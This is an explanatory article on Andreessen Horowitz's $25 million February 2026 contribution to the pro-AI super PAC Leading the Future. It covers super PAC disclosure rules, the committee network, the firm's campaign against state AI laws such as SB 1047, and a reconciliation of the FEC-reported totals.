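# Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's $25 million contribution to the Leading the Future super PAC

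## The donors, the super PAC and the rules on political money

On 11 February 2026, the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favour light, national rules for artificial intelligence. The public learned of the gift on 15 April, when the committee filed its quarterly accounts with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The committee held $51.1 million on 31 March, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported the news the evening of the filing.

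Andreessen and Horowitz founded their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, in 2009. It is also called a16z because its name has sixteen letters between the "a" and the "z". Before that, Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, one of the first popular web browsers, and co-founded Netscape, where Horowitz also worked. The two then built and sold a software company together.

A venture capital firm collects money from pension funds, university endowments and rich individuals, and uses it to buy shares in young private companies. Most of those companies fail or return little. The firm profits from the few that grow very large, by selling its shares to a buyer or on the stock market, and it typically keeps about a fifth of the profit on top of a yearly fee. A law that delays a company's product or adds legal risk therefore hurts a16z by lowering what buyers will pay for the shares a16z holds. a16z owns shares in OpenAI,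 the maker of ChatGPT. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report from June 2026, OpenAI planned to list on the stock market later that year. Early investors can usually begin selling their shares for cash once a company lists.

### What a super PAC may do

A political action committee, or PAC, pools donations to influence elections. An ordinary PAC may take no more than $5,000 a year from an individual and give no more than $5,000 to a candidate per election. Super PACs are exempt from the first limit because of two 2010 court rulings, which the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* describes. In January, the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that companies and unions may spend their own money on advertisements for or against candidates. In March, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that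 the government may not limit contributions to a committee that does only this kind of independent spending. The courts reasoned that contribution limits exist to prevent corruption, and that money a candidate does not control gives donors little to trade for favors. Critics answer that many super PACs work as extensions of a campaign, even though they are legally separate.

The FEC approved the first such committees that July. Under its current rules, set out in *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, a super PAC may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but nothing from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations. The rules do not bar private investment firms. The April accounts attribute half of a16z's gift, $12.5 million, to each founder, which is 2,500 times what one person may give an ordinary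 PAC in a year.

In exchange, a super PAC may not give money to candidates or parties. It makes independent expenditures instead, which the FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* defines as spending on a message that "expressly advocates" the victory or defeat of an identifiable candidate and that the spender has not coordinated with any candidate, campaign or party. The law does not limit the amount. Coordinated spending counts as an in-kind contribution to the campaign, which a super PAC may not make. The Congressional Research Service describes the question of what counts as coordination as highly complex and dependent on the circumstances of each case, though the core rule is that the two sides may not discuss certain strategic information or the timing of the advertisements.

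The FEC also has a test for whether a message "expressly advocates" a candidate's election or defeat. A message that uses phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat" meets the test. A message without such phrases meets it if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or defeat the candidate, regardless of what the advertiser intended.

### Who must name their donors, and when

Super PACs must name everyone who gives them more than $200 in a year, but the public sees the spending long before it sees the donors. The FEC may require a report of an independent expenditure within 24 or 48 hours, depending on its size and date, but donors appear only in periodic reports. Under the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*, a gift made on 11 February fell in the quarter ending 31 March. The report for that quarter was due on 15 April, nine weeks after the gift. Committees may file monthly instead,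 and if Leading the Future had done so, it would have had to disclose the gift by 20 March.

The delay matters most near an election. The last reports due before the election on 3 November 2026 covered money received up to 14 October. A donation made on 15 October would not have been disclosed until 3 December, a month after the polls closed.

A nonprofit organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code faces much looser rules. Its primary purpose must be promoting "social welfare", and campaign work may not be its main activity. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* notes that the tax authorities have been criticised for never explaining how to measure that. The group files a yearly return, and the public version does not identify its donors. It can still run "issue ads" that praise or attack a named candidate's record on AI. If it pays for independent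 expenditures, or for certain advertisements that mention a federal candidate shortly before an election, some donors may have to appear in FEC reports. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, therefore slightly overstated the case in January 2026 when it wrote that a group which avoids phrases like "vote for" owes nothing beyond the annual return. Donors can nevertheless use a 501(c)(4) to pay for political argument without being named, and reporters commonly call this money "dark money".

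### Preemption

Most of this spending concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. If Congress passed a law reserving the regulation of AI safety to the federal government, New York could no longer enforce those requirements. Companies would have to meet only federal safety requirements, which might be stricter than New York's or might not exist.

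Leading the Future asks for a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. That description fits the ten-year moratorium on state AI rules that a16z and OpenAI had supported earlier in 2025, which would have blocked state rules without setting a federal standard. It would be less accurate for a bill that imposed real duties on AI companies nationwide. Because the phrase could mean either, it is hard to tell what a candidate who supports a "national framework" favors until there is a bill to read.

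### The launch of Leading the Future

The network went public in late August 2025. Its launch release, which the business news site Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), gave its mission as keeping the United States the global leader in AI. The group planned to support candidates of either party who shared its agenda and oppose those who did not, in both primaries and general elections, starting in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The release named no bill and did not mention overriding state law. The group's two leaders were more direct with the *Wall Street Journal*. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes them complaining of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation".

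The super PAC's two leaders come from opposite parties. Zac Moffatt founded and runs Targeted Victory, a digital consulting firm whose clients include most major Republican committees, and he was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. Since 2023 Vlasto has also been a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network.

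That last job explains much of Leading the Future's design. Fairshake, with a16z among its largest donors, spent $10 million in 2024 against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and critic of cryptocurrency. Moore (2025) points out in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that Leading the Future copied Fairshake's combination of super PACs and nonprofits, and planned to grade candidates on scorecards as a related crypto group had done. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and major Democratic donor who had also given to Fairshake, broke with it over the advertisements against Brown in an angry email to a16z's founders and others. A year later he was among the named backers of Leading the Future.

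The others were a16z itself; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna; Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir; and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. According to the release, supporters had committed "more than $100 million" in total.

That sum was the total of commitments to the whole planned operation, so it does not match what any single committee reported. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 lists $50.1 million in contributions. a16z gave $25 million of this, in a first gift days before the launch, the Brockmans gave another $25 million, and Perplexity gave $100,000. Conway's $500,000 and $250,000 from Lonsdale's company went to affiliated super PACs. Named donors had therefore given $50.85 million by the end of 2025, about half of the announced figure. The network's own count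 for the same months was $125 million, NOTUS reported in January 2026. The difference could be money given to the nonprofit side or pledges not yet paid, but the FEC's records don't show which.

### The network

Five bodies make up what the following sections call the Leading the Future network.

| Body | Legal form | Role | Must it name its donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC, registered August 2025 | Collects the largest gifts and funds the affiliates | Yes |
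| Think Big | Super PAC | Spends in Democratic contests | Yes |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Spends in support of Republicans | Yes |
| Building the Future | Super PAC, announced August 2026 | Backs candidates who support data centres | Yes |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit, launched October 2025 | Issue advertising and grassroots campaigns | Generally not |

The lead committee, Leading the Future, distributes money to other committees. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), a database kept by a publication that covers the politics of AI, shows no independent expenditures by Leading the Future itself up to 4 June 2026. It shows transfers of $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission in December 2025, and the same again on 24 February 2026, thirteen days after a16z's second gift. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that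 Leading the Future also gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state political committee, in the first quarter of 2026.

The split by party lets the same donors help Democrats and Republicans at once, and it puts some distance between the donors and the advertisements. *Leading the Future*, a profile by tech industry critic Molly White's project Citation Needed, argues that passing money through several layers obscures where it came from. That charge is only partly fair to the super PACs, because their accounts name their donors. A voter who looks up Think Big finds Leading the Future as its main donor, then has to open Leading the Future's accounts to find a16z.

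Build American AI is a nonprofit that has not had to tell the public who its donors are. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it at its launch as an offshoot of the super PAC that would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, mainly to argue for federal instead of state regulation. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, is a former vice president of Moffatt's firm, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026). The lead committee's accounts for 2025 show one donation to it, of $500,000. (NOTUS reported the transfer as $5 million, which the accounts do not support.) Yet Build American AI had about $50 million on hand by the end of August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). That is almost as much as the lead committee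 held in March. The public can see a16z's $25 million gift because it went to a super PAC, but would not see a gift to the nonprofit from the firm or anyone else.

In the same week, Build American AI announced the network's newest super PAC, Building the Future, as part of a campaign to defend the construction of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. Building the Future was to support both state and federal candidates, and it did not begin advertising until mid-October.

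Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates of both parties who favour stronger AI safeguards. Like Leading the Future, it combines super PACs with a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit's only disclosed donor as of April 2026 was OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which gave $20 million.

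## How the firm came to fund a campaign against state AI laws, 2023 to January 2026

a16z was arguing against AI regulation before it spent money on elections. In June 2023 Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the website of a16z. He called the fear that AI will kill everyone a "category error", because software has no wants of its own, and he described the wider worry about AI as a moral panic. He did accept two dangers. Criminals and hostile governments would use AI to do harm, which he thought existing criminal law and AI-based defences could handle. And China might win the race to dominate AI, which he ranked as the greatest risk of all. He told a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'...*.

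In the essay, Andreessen made an argument about regulation that the firm has repeated ever since. Economists sometimes describe reform movements as alliances of "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the Baptists who sincerely wanted Prohibition and the bootleggers who got rich selling alcohol once it was illegal. Andreessen argued that people who sincerely fear AI provide cover for large companies that want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises his remedy as letting large companies and startups build AI without government interference, letting open-source AI spread freely, and denying the large companies a protected cartel.

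That October, Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and compared the deaths that AI could have prevented to murder. His list of enemies included the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until someone shows it is safe.

In December, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that the firm would "for the first time" support political candidates financially, and would judge them on technology alone. He wanted AI to obey existing laws but opposed "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are the arithmetic operations a computer performs, and their number is a common measure of the computing used to train an AI model. Two months later, a California bill used that measure.

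### SB 1047 and the Little Tech Agenda

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. After early amendments, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. No publicly released model had yet reached that number of operations. The bill would have required developers to test such models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm before releasing them, and to be able to shut down any copies they still controlled. The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, Fortune (2024) reported.

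a16z joined the fight late but loudly. In June one of its partners urged founders to call their representatives in the state assembly, which had yet to vote. On 1 July Wiener replied in an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), addressed also to a well-known startup incubator that opposed the bill. He said that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving it.

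Four days later the founders published *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), a general statement of the firm's politics. "Little Tech" is their name for startups, as opposed to "Big Tech" companies such as Google. They wrote that bad government policy was now the "#1 threat" to Little Tech, and argued that successful companies use their political influence to obtain laws that new competitors cannot survive. They said a16z would therefore support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who didn't, whatever their party or other views, and would fight "with all of our resources".

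Within two weeks they applied this test to the presidential election. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said on a podcast quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024). A source told Fortune that the two men would give to Trump personally, not through the firm. The firm's own political money was going to a committee that worked with both parties.

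The campaign against SB 1047 succeeded in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Brice (2024) credited Martin Casado, another a16z partner, with a "winning crusade". The venture capital industry's trade association, NVCA (2024), also opposed the bill, writing to the assembly that it could stifle innovation and harm California's economy. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, warned in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. Newsom's explanation for the veto was in tension with the firm's case. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, whereas a16z had complained that it would reach too many small developers.

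### What Fairshake taught the firm

By July 2024 a16z had given $44 million to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network. In *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, the critic Karpf (2024) counted this as most of the nearly $50 million the firm had given to political committees since Horowitz's announcement.

Fairshake's method began with a large reserve. A super PAC with tens of millions of dollars can enter almost any race at short notice, so politicians have to consider the money even if the group never spends it against them. Fairshake made the threat credible by spending heavily against a few opponents, including the $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman who lost his primary that June. Few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so Fairshake's advertisements rarely mentioned it and focused on whatever else might hurt the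 candidate.

It also rewarded allies in both parties, through one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans. In the election where it helped defeat Sherrod Brown, it spent about $10 million each on two other Democrats running for the Senate, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, who both won. Legislators in either party could therefore expect it to spend money for them if they supported the industry or against them if they opposed it.

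It is hard to say how many of these results Fairshake caused. Porter was trailing before the vote, and pro-Israel groups spent far more than Fairshake did against Bowman. But politicians voting on a cryptocurrency bill could not rule out that the money had made a difference, and that doubt was enough to make the method attractive to other industries.

This approach was harder to apply to AI because voters were already worried about its effect on jobs and energy bills. Brad Carson of Public First told NOTUS that everyone has a view on AI, so the industry could not count on a complacent public. Carson had an obvious interest in saying so, but the difference is real, and an industry can more easily buy influence over a policy that few voters follow.

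### The firm's case against state AI laws

a16z's argument starts with the cost of compliance. A large company already employs lawyers who can interpret a new law and deal with the regulator. A startup has to hire outside lawyers with money it would otherwise spend on engineers and computing. SB 1047 was therefore a "regressive tax" on innovation, according to a16z partner Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. In a letter to Wiener that August, a16z (2024) added that developers would have to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. Anyone signing such a document would be guessing about uncertain dangers, the firm argued, and lawyers would advise them to list every danger they could think of.

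Wiener answered that startups were not covered. A developer had no obligations to the state unless its model passed both thresholds, and the large companies whose models would pass them had already promised the White House that they would test their models. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so a developer who made an honest but wrong prediction would not have committed a crime.

The firm replied that the $100 million threshold protected nobody, because several startups it had funded had raised well over that sum to train their models. This shows that the law could cover a young company, but not that it could cover a small one, since a company with $100 million to spend on training a single model can also afford a lawyer. To show how quickly the law would spread, the firm pointed to a lower threshold in the bill, 3 × 10^25 operations, and counted three existing models that had probably used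 that much computing, but these were made by Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of them a small company.

a16z was on firmer ground about fine-tuning, which means taking an existing model and training it further for a particular purpose. Many startups work this way because it is far cheaper than building a model from nothing. The lower threshold applied to fine-tuning, and in the version of the bill that a16z was reading it counted only computing and not cost. Wiener changed this later in August, exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, and he also removed the criminal penalty for false statements. a16z still opposed the bill.

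Some critics thought the campaign was dishonest as well as wrong. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, accused the bill's opponents of "lies and half-truths", but granted that other writers had made a reasonable case against the bill. The worst exaggerations were about prison. Midha wrote that no rational founder would "risk jail time" to advance AI, though the firm conceded in its letter that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury has to be purposeful.

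On this argument, these costs multiply by fifty because a company that sells software online has customers in every state and may have to follow every state's law. Midha predicted in 2024 that other states would copy California. By the middle of 2025, state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills (Tene, *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*). Andreessen was among those warning of a "patchwork" of state rules (Bellan and Zeff 2025, *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*). a16z had also argued in its letter to Wiener that the Constitution bars a state from burdening trade between states out of proportion to the benefit at home.

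This objection is stronger than the one about startups, because conflicting definitions and deadlines are a nuisance to a company of any size. But the states had enacted only dozens of the 1,000 bills, and several of the most contested proposals applied only to the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act, for example, was written for companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their most advanced models. Such companies can afford to file similar reports in several states. Fifty sets of rules are a reason for Congress to write one good set, but they don't justify forbidding the states to act while Congress does nothing.

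Finally, the firm argues that delay helps China. a16z told Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", making it the worst time to burden American ones. Midha said that regulating AI at home while rivals pressed ahead was like waging war on oneself. The argument depends on how long a law would delay American companies. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain", meaning that the rules might even help the United States. That is plausible for a duty to publish a safety plan, but less obviously true of SB 1047, which would have let California's attorney general ask a court to order the shutdown of a model.

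### Does the firm profit from weak rules?

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that criticises AI companies, made the fullest case that a16z's politics serve its investments. Johnston's *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (2026) surveyed 18 companies the firm has funded. One, Doublespeed, received $1 million from a16z in October 2025. It uses racks of phones to run thousands of fake social media accounts, so that AI-generated advertising looks like posts by ordinary people. Its founder said some of the supplement advertising he had worked on earlier should be "kind of illegal".

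Some of the other companies in the survey make AI companion apps that Johnston links to suicide, and others run gambling platforms that he says try to get around the law. Another hosts thousands of AI models for making deepfakes, 96% of them aimed at identifiable women. Johnston concludes that a16z would profit from the lax rules it favours. The firm did not respond to his request for comment.

Johnston chose these companies because they were the firm's "most notorious" investments, and says that they are not a full picture of its portfolio. In 2024 a16z told Wiener that it had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, so the survey can't show how a typical one behaves. SB 1047 also would not have covered most of the conduct that Johnston describes, because the bill concerned catastrophic harm from very large models. The survey is better evidence about laws on deepfakes, fake accounts and companion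 apps, because stricter state rules in those areas would clearly lose some of the firm's companies money.

The firm rejects the idea that it is defending its own profits. In a later essay on regulation, a16z wrote that it built its political programme "to stand up for builders and innovators", and it again accused advocacy groups of helping large companies protect their market share. But by Andreessen's own reasoning about bootleggers, people should be suspicious of anyone who profits from the policy they recommend, and a16z profits when there are fewer rules. Andreessen also wrote that it is not enough to question people's motives and that their arguments deserve an answer. His firm's arguments deserve one too, and its complaints about fine-tuning and conflicting state laws would have been reasonable whoever made them.

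### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, a16z requested a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. OpenAI, Meta and Google also asked for federal preemption, which is a problem for the Little Tech argument. If state laws protected large companies from startups, the large companies should have wanted to keep them, though they may have hoped to shape a federal law more to their liking.

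Republicans in the House of Representatives then put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that the ban was a top priority for Meta and for venture capital firms such as a16z. The ban went well beyond what the firm had asked for. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws they had passed against deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, along with any limits on how companies develop models. Midha had argued a year earlier that governments should leave models alone and regulate their misuse, but the firm was now supporting a measure that would have blocked many state laws against misuse.

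Senator Ted Cruz spent several weeks rewriting the ban to fit the Senate's rules, making it a condition of federal broadband funding. But on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, Inside Privacy reported, and Cruz voted with the majority. Republicans needed every vote they could find and were not willing to risk the bill for the AI industry. The rest of the bill passed the same day on the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

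The firm's spending on federal lobbying rose from $950,000 in 2023 to $1.8 million in 2024, and had reached $1.49 million by late August 2025, according to Alamalhodaei (2025), in *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*. The 2025 figure was slightly more than the venture capital industry's trade association had spent. Sequoia Capital, a well-known rival, had spent $120,000. Other venture capitalists also disliked SB 1047, but few were paying for a permanent operation in Washington.

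Meanwhile, states continued to pursue AI laws. Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that in early August a16z and Y Combinator were backing a "lobbying blitz" to persuade New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to veto the RAISE Act. She signed it in December after negotiating changes.

An attempt that autumn to attach a limit on state AI laws to the annual defence bill also failed. In December, Trump instead signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Johnston writes that a16z "successfully pushed" for the order and notes that former partners of the firm had taken important government jobs. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, was advising the White House on AI. The firm therefore probably influenced the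 order, but this evidence does not show what it asked for. It had publicly asked for an act of Congress.

A president cannot cancel a state law by order. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute, and no federal statute on AI safety existed. A later president could also revoke the order. To get lasting preemption, the firm still needed a majority in Congress, including some Democrats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

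### The first $25 million

a16z had begun paying for such a majority in the summer. On 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the Senate's vote, it gave Leading the Future $25 million. Perplexity's $100,000 arrived on the same day. Greg and Anna Brockman gave their $25 million on 12 September, about two weeks after the public launch. When the group announced commitments of more than $100 million, therefore, its lead committee had received $25.1 million, and nearly all of it came from a16z.

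The amounts became public on 30 January 2026, when the committee filed its year-end report. News accounts of the filing attributed the gift to the founders. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million, and NOTUS wrote that they had done so "personally".

The filing does not support the word "personally". Leading the Future lists a single payment of $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, which manages the firm's investment funds. It also lists $12.5 million for each founder with the note "partnership attribution", which means that the entry assigns part of the firm's contribution to an individual partner and does not record additional money. The committee's total contributions for the year confirm this. They were $50.1 million, and separate gifts from the founders would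 have brought them to $75.1 million.

The payment came from the firm, although the accounts don't show whether the firm later deducted it from the founders' shares of the profits. By contrast, the Brockmans each appear as an individual donor of $12.5 million. OpenAI gave nothing in its own name and appears only as Greg Brockman's employer.

After its December transfers to its affiliates, Leading the Future ended 2025 with $39.3 million on hand.

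## The February 2026 contribution and what the April filing shows

Leading the Future's next report to the FEC, filed on 15 April 2026, starts from that balance. It covers January to March and lists only one contribution, $25 million given on 11 February by A16Z Capital Management, LLC, of Menlo Park, California. As in the 2025 accounts, two further entries attribute half of the payment to each founder.

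The committee reported zero on the form's line for donations too small to list by name, as it had in 2025. It therefore had four donors in its first seven and a half months: a16z, Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman and Perplexity.

The committee started the year with $39.27 million. It took in $25.23 million, made up of the gift and $225,222 in bank interest, and paid out $13.35 million. That left $51.14 million on 31 March, 30% more than at the start of the year. Without the gift, it would have ended the quarter with about $26.1 million, a third less than it started with.

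### Did the firm give the money, or the founders?

News reports describe the gift both ways, and the rules support both descriptions. A limited liability company (LLC) can choose how it is taxed, and the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions* explains that the commission follows that choice. An LLC that files its taxes as a corporation may give to a super PAC in its own name. If it files as a partnership, or has made no choice, its gift counts as coming from both the partnership and the partners. The committee that receives the money has to report both but counts the money only once in its total.

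In an FEC example, a firm's four partners take 30%, 20%, 25% and 25% of the profits. If the firm gives $1,000 to a candidate, the partners have contributed $300, $200, $250 and $250. The partners may also agree on a different split or leave some partners out, but the firm must then take the money only from the contributing partners' profits, in the agreed amounts.

a16z named two people and assigned them equal halves. If Andreessen and Horowitz are the LLC's only members and share its profits equally, this is the ordinary proportional split. If the LLC has other members, the rules required it to charge the whole $25 million to the two founders. Either way, each man should have ended up $12.5 million poorer. The accounts do not show the deduction itself. "The firm gave" therefore describes where the payment came from, and "the founders gave" describes who should have borne the cost.

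For an ordinary PAC, this rule stops donors from evading the $5,000 limit by giving again through a partnership. Super PACs have no limit, so for them the rule's only purpose is to let the public see who is behind an LLC. For years the FEC's commissioners could not agree to enforce it, and cases ended in 3–3 votes. *Donors and Super PACs Beware*, a bulletin from the law firm Nossaman, describes the case that changed this, which involved two $100,000 gifts from LLCs to a super PAC. A majority of commissioners found that the rule applied and gave notice that the FEC would enforce it.

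The FEC may have been unable to act in 2026. In October 2025 it had only two of its six commissioners and had lacked a quorum since May, according to *Money in Politics Roundup* (Massoglia, 2025), published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Leading the Future named the two founders anyway. If A16Z Capital Management had filed its taxes as a corporation, the company could have appeared alone, as Perplexity did.

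The founders could have donated personally, as they reportedly planned to do for Trump in 2024. That they paid for the AI campaign from the firm's account suggests they regarded it as part of the business. The gift is therefore better evidence of the firm's political strategy than personal donations would have been.

### The payments out

The committee spent $351,524 on running costs in the quarter, and the interest on its bank account covered nearly two-thirds of that. About $279,000 went to Prusik Partners, a company in Henderson, Nevada, for legal fees and consulting on strategy, management and communications. The rest went to insurance, compliance work and a small legal bill.

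The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, accused the committee of using Prusik to hide its consultants' identities. The committee's filings are consistent with the accusation but don't prove it. Neither its 2025 report nor the April one lists payments to either of the committee's leaders or to Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory. The two reports show about $665,000 in payments to Prusik. They list the kinds of service the committee bought from Prusik but not who did the work. Paying consultants through another company is legal.

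The transfers to other political groups were far larger:

| Date in 2026 | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Think Big | $5 million |
| 24 February | American Mission | $5 million |
| 4 March | American Mission Florida | $3 million |

Leading the Future paid $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee whose existence nobody had previously reported, according to the Tech Oversight Project, which guessed that it would spend on the race for governor. In June an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) confirmed that the network had funded a group supporting the Republican candidate Byron Donalds, in a state where politicians were fighting over AI regulation. Leading the Future's report describes American Mission Florida as a "non-federal committee", so anyone who wants to know how it spent the money has to search Florida's records rather than the FEC's.

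The line for independent expenditures reads zero, because the affiliates bought the advertisements and reported them in their own accounts.

On 1 January, Leading the Future already had three times the $13 million it transferred, so it would be wrong to conclude that a16z's gift paid for those transfers. The gift kept the reserve large while the committee spent. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the committee sent another $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter and held $31.5 million at the end of June. Without the gift, it could still have made all these transfers from its 2025 donations, but it would have had about $6.5 million left for the general election. That is too little for a super PAC that wants politicians to worry about what it might spend, as Fairshake did.

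### Why the gift stayed out of sight for nine weeks

The quarterly filing schedule accounts for most of the delay. A pre-primary report might have shortened it. FEC rules require a committee that files quarterly to also file a report shortly before a primary if it has made contributions or expenditures in connection with that election. Leading the Future left this spending to its affiliates. Its April report covers the whole quarter, so it filed no other reports in between.

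Texas and North Carolina held their primaries on 3 March and Illinois on 17 March, and the network was active in all three states. On 6 April, nine days before the filing, Moffatt told Fox News that "recent success across other primaries" had allowed the group to expand. In March, a voter who traced an affiliate's advertisement back to Leading the Future would have found only the January accounts, which did not include the second gift.

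Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026), published on 13 February, also gave an outdated total. It put the donations from Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and other technology leaders at $50 million, but they had reached $75 million two days earlier.

The delay hid less than it might have, because the January accounts had already identified a16z and the Brockmans as the committee's two main sources of money. But voters in the March primaries could not know that the firm had since doubled its contribution, or that its share of all the money the committee had received had risen from half to two-thirds. The same rules would have allowed a more serious gap in disclosure if an unknown donor had made a first gift on the same date.

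### Reconciling the totals

The $51.1 million in the April filing is what the lead committee alone had left after its transfers. It is different from the "$51 Million Midterm Haul" in Bloomberg Government's January headline, which referred to the $50.8 million that Leading the Future and its affiliated super PACs raised in 2025.

By its own count, the network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported. In April the network said it had raised another $15 million in the first quarter of 2026, for a total of $140 million, according to Benzinga, a financial news outlet citing CNBC.

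| Figure | Body and date | What it includes | What no FEC filing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51.1 million | Leading the Future, on 31 March 2026 | Cash on hand after all transfers | Nothing |
| About $75 million | Leading the Future, August 2025 to March 2026 | $75.1 million in contributions; some counts add $0.4 million in interest | Nothing |
| $125 million | The network's own count for the second half of 2025 | Super PACs and nonprofit, probably with unpaid pledges | About $74 million |
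| $140 million | The network's own count to the end of March 2026 | The same, plus $15 million for the first quarter | About $64 million |

The last column subtracts the amount named donors had given to the network's super PACs by each date, which was $50.85 million at the end of 2025 and $75.85 million at the end of March.

Published versions of the $75 million figure differ slightly. Transformer's tracker includes interest and gives $75.54 million, while Citation Needed leaves it out and gives $75.1 million for the lead committee. Citation Needed's total for the network's super PACs, $80.8 million, appears to count $5 million twice. It credits Think Big with raising $5.5 million, but NOTUS reported that only $500,000 of that came from Ron Conway. The other $5 million was the December transfer from Leading the Future.

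The $125 million is harder to explain, but unpaid pledges may account for part of it. In October 2025, Massoglia reported that Andreessen and Horowitz had pledged $50 million to the network and that the Brockmans had committed another $50 million. Each pair had paid half by the end of the year. If the network counted the full pledges as money raised, $50 million of its total had not yet arrived. That amount and the $50.85 million in the filings add up to about $101 million, leaving about $24 million unexplained.

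Build American AI, the nonprofit, probably accounts for most of that. The network told reporters that it had $70 million on hand at the start of 2026, while its super PACs reported a combined $49.6 million. Cash on hand excludes pledges, so the remaining $20 million or so must have been in an account that the FEC's records don't cover, most likely the nonprofit's. The figures would fit if Build American AI had raised around $24 million and spent some of it on its autumn advertising. This is a reconstruction, and other combinations of pledges and donations would also fit.

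It would also explain a discrepancy that The Tech Oversight Project noticed on the day of the filing. The network had announced $15 million in new money for the first quarter, but its lead committee alone had received $25 million. The group wrote that it was unclear whether a16z's gift was "related to prior commitments" or additional. If the network had counted the firm's whole $50 million pledge in 2025, it would not have counted the February payment as new money, and the $15 million would have come from somewhere else. Citation Needed's list of the network's top donors contains no other gift from those months, so the $15 million probably went to the nonprofit or had only been pledged.

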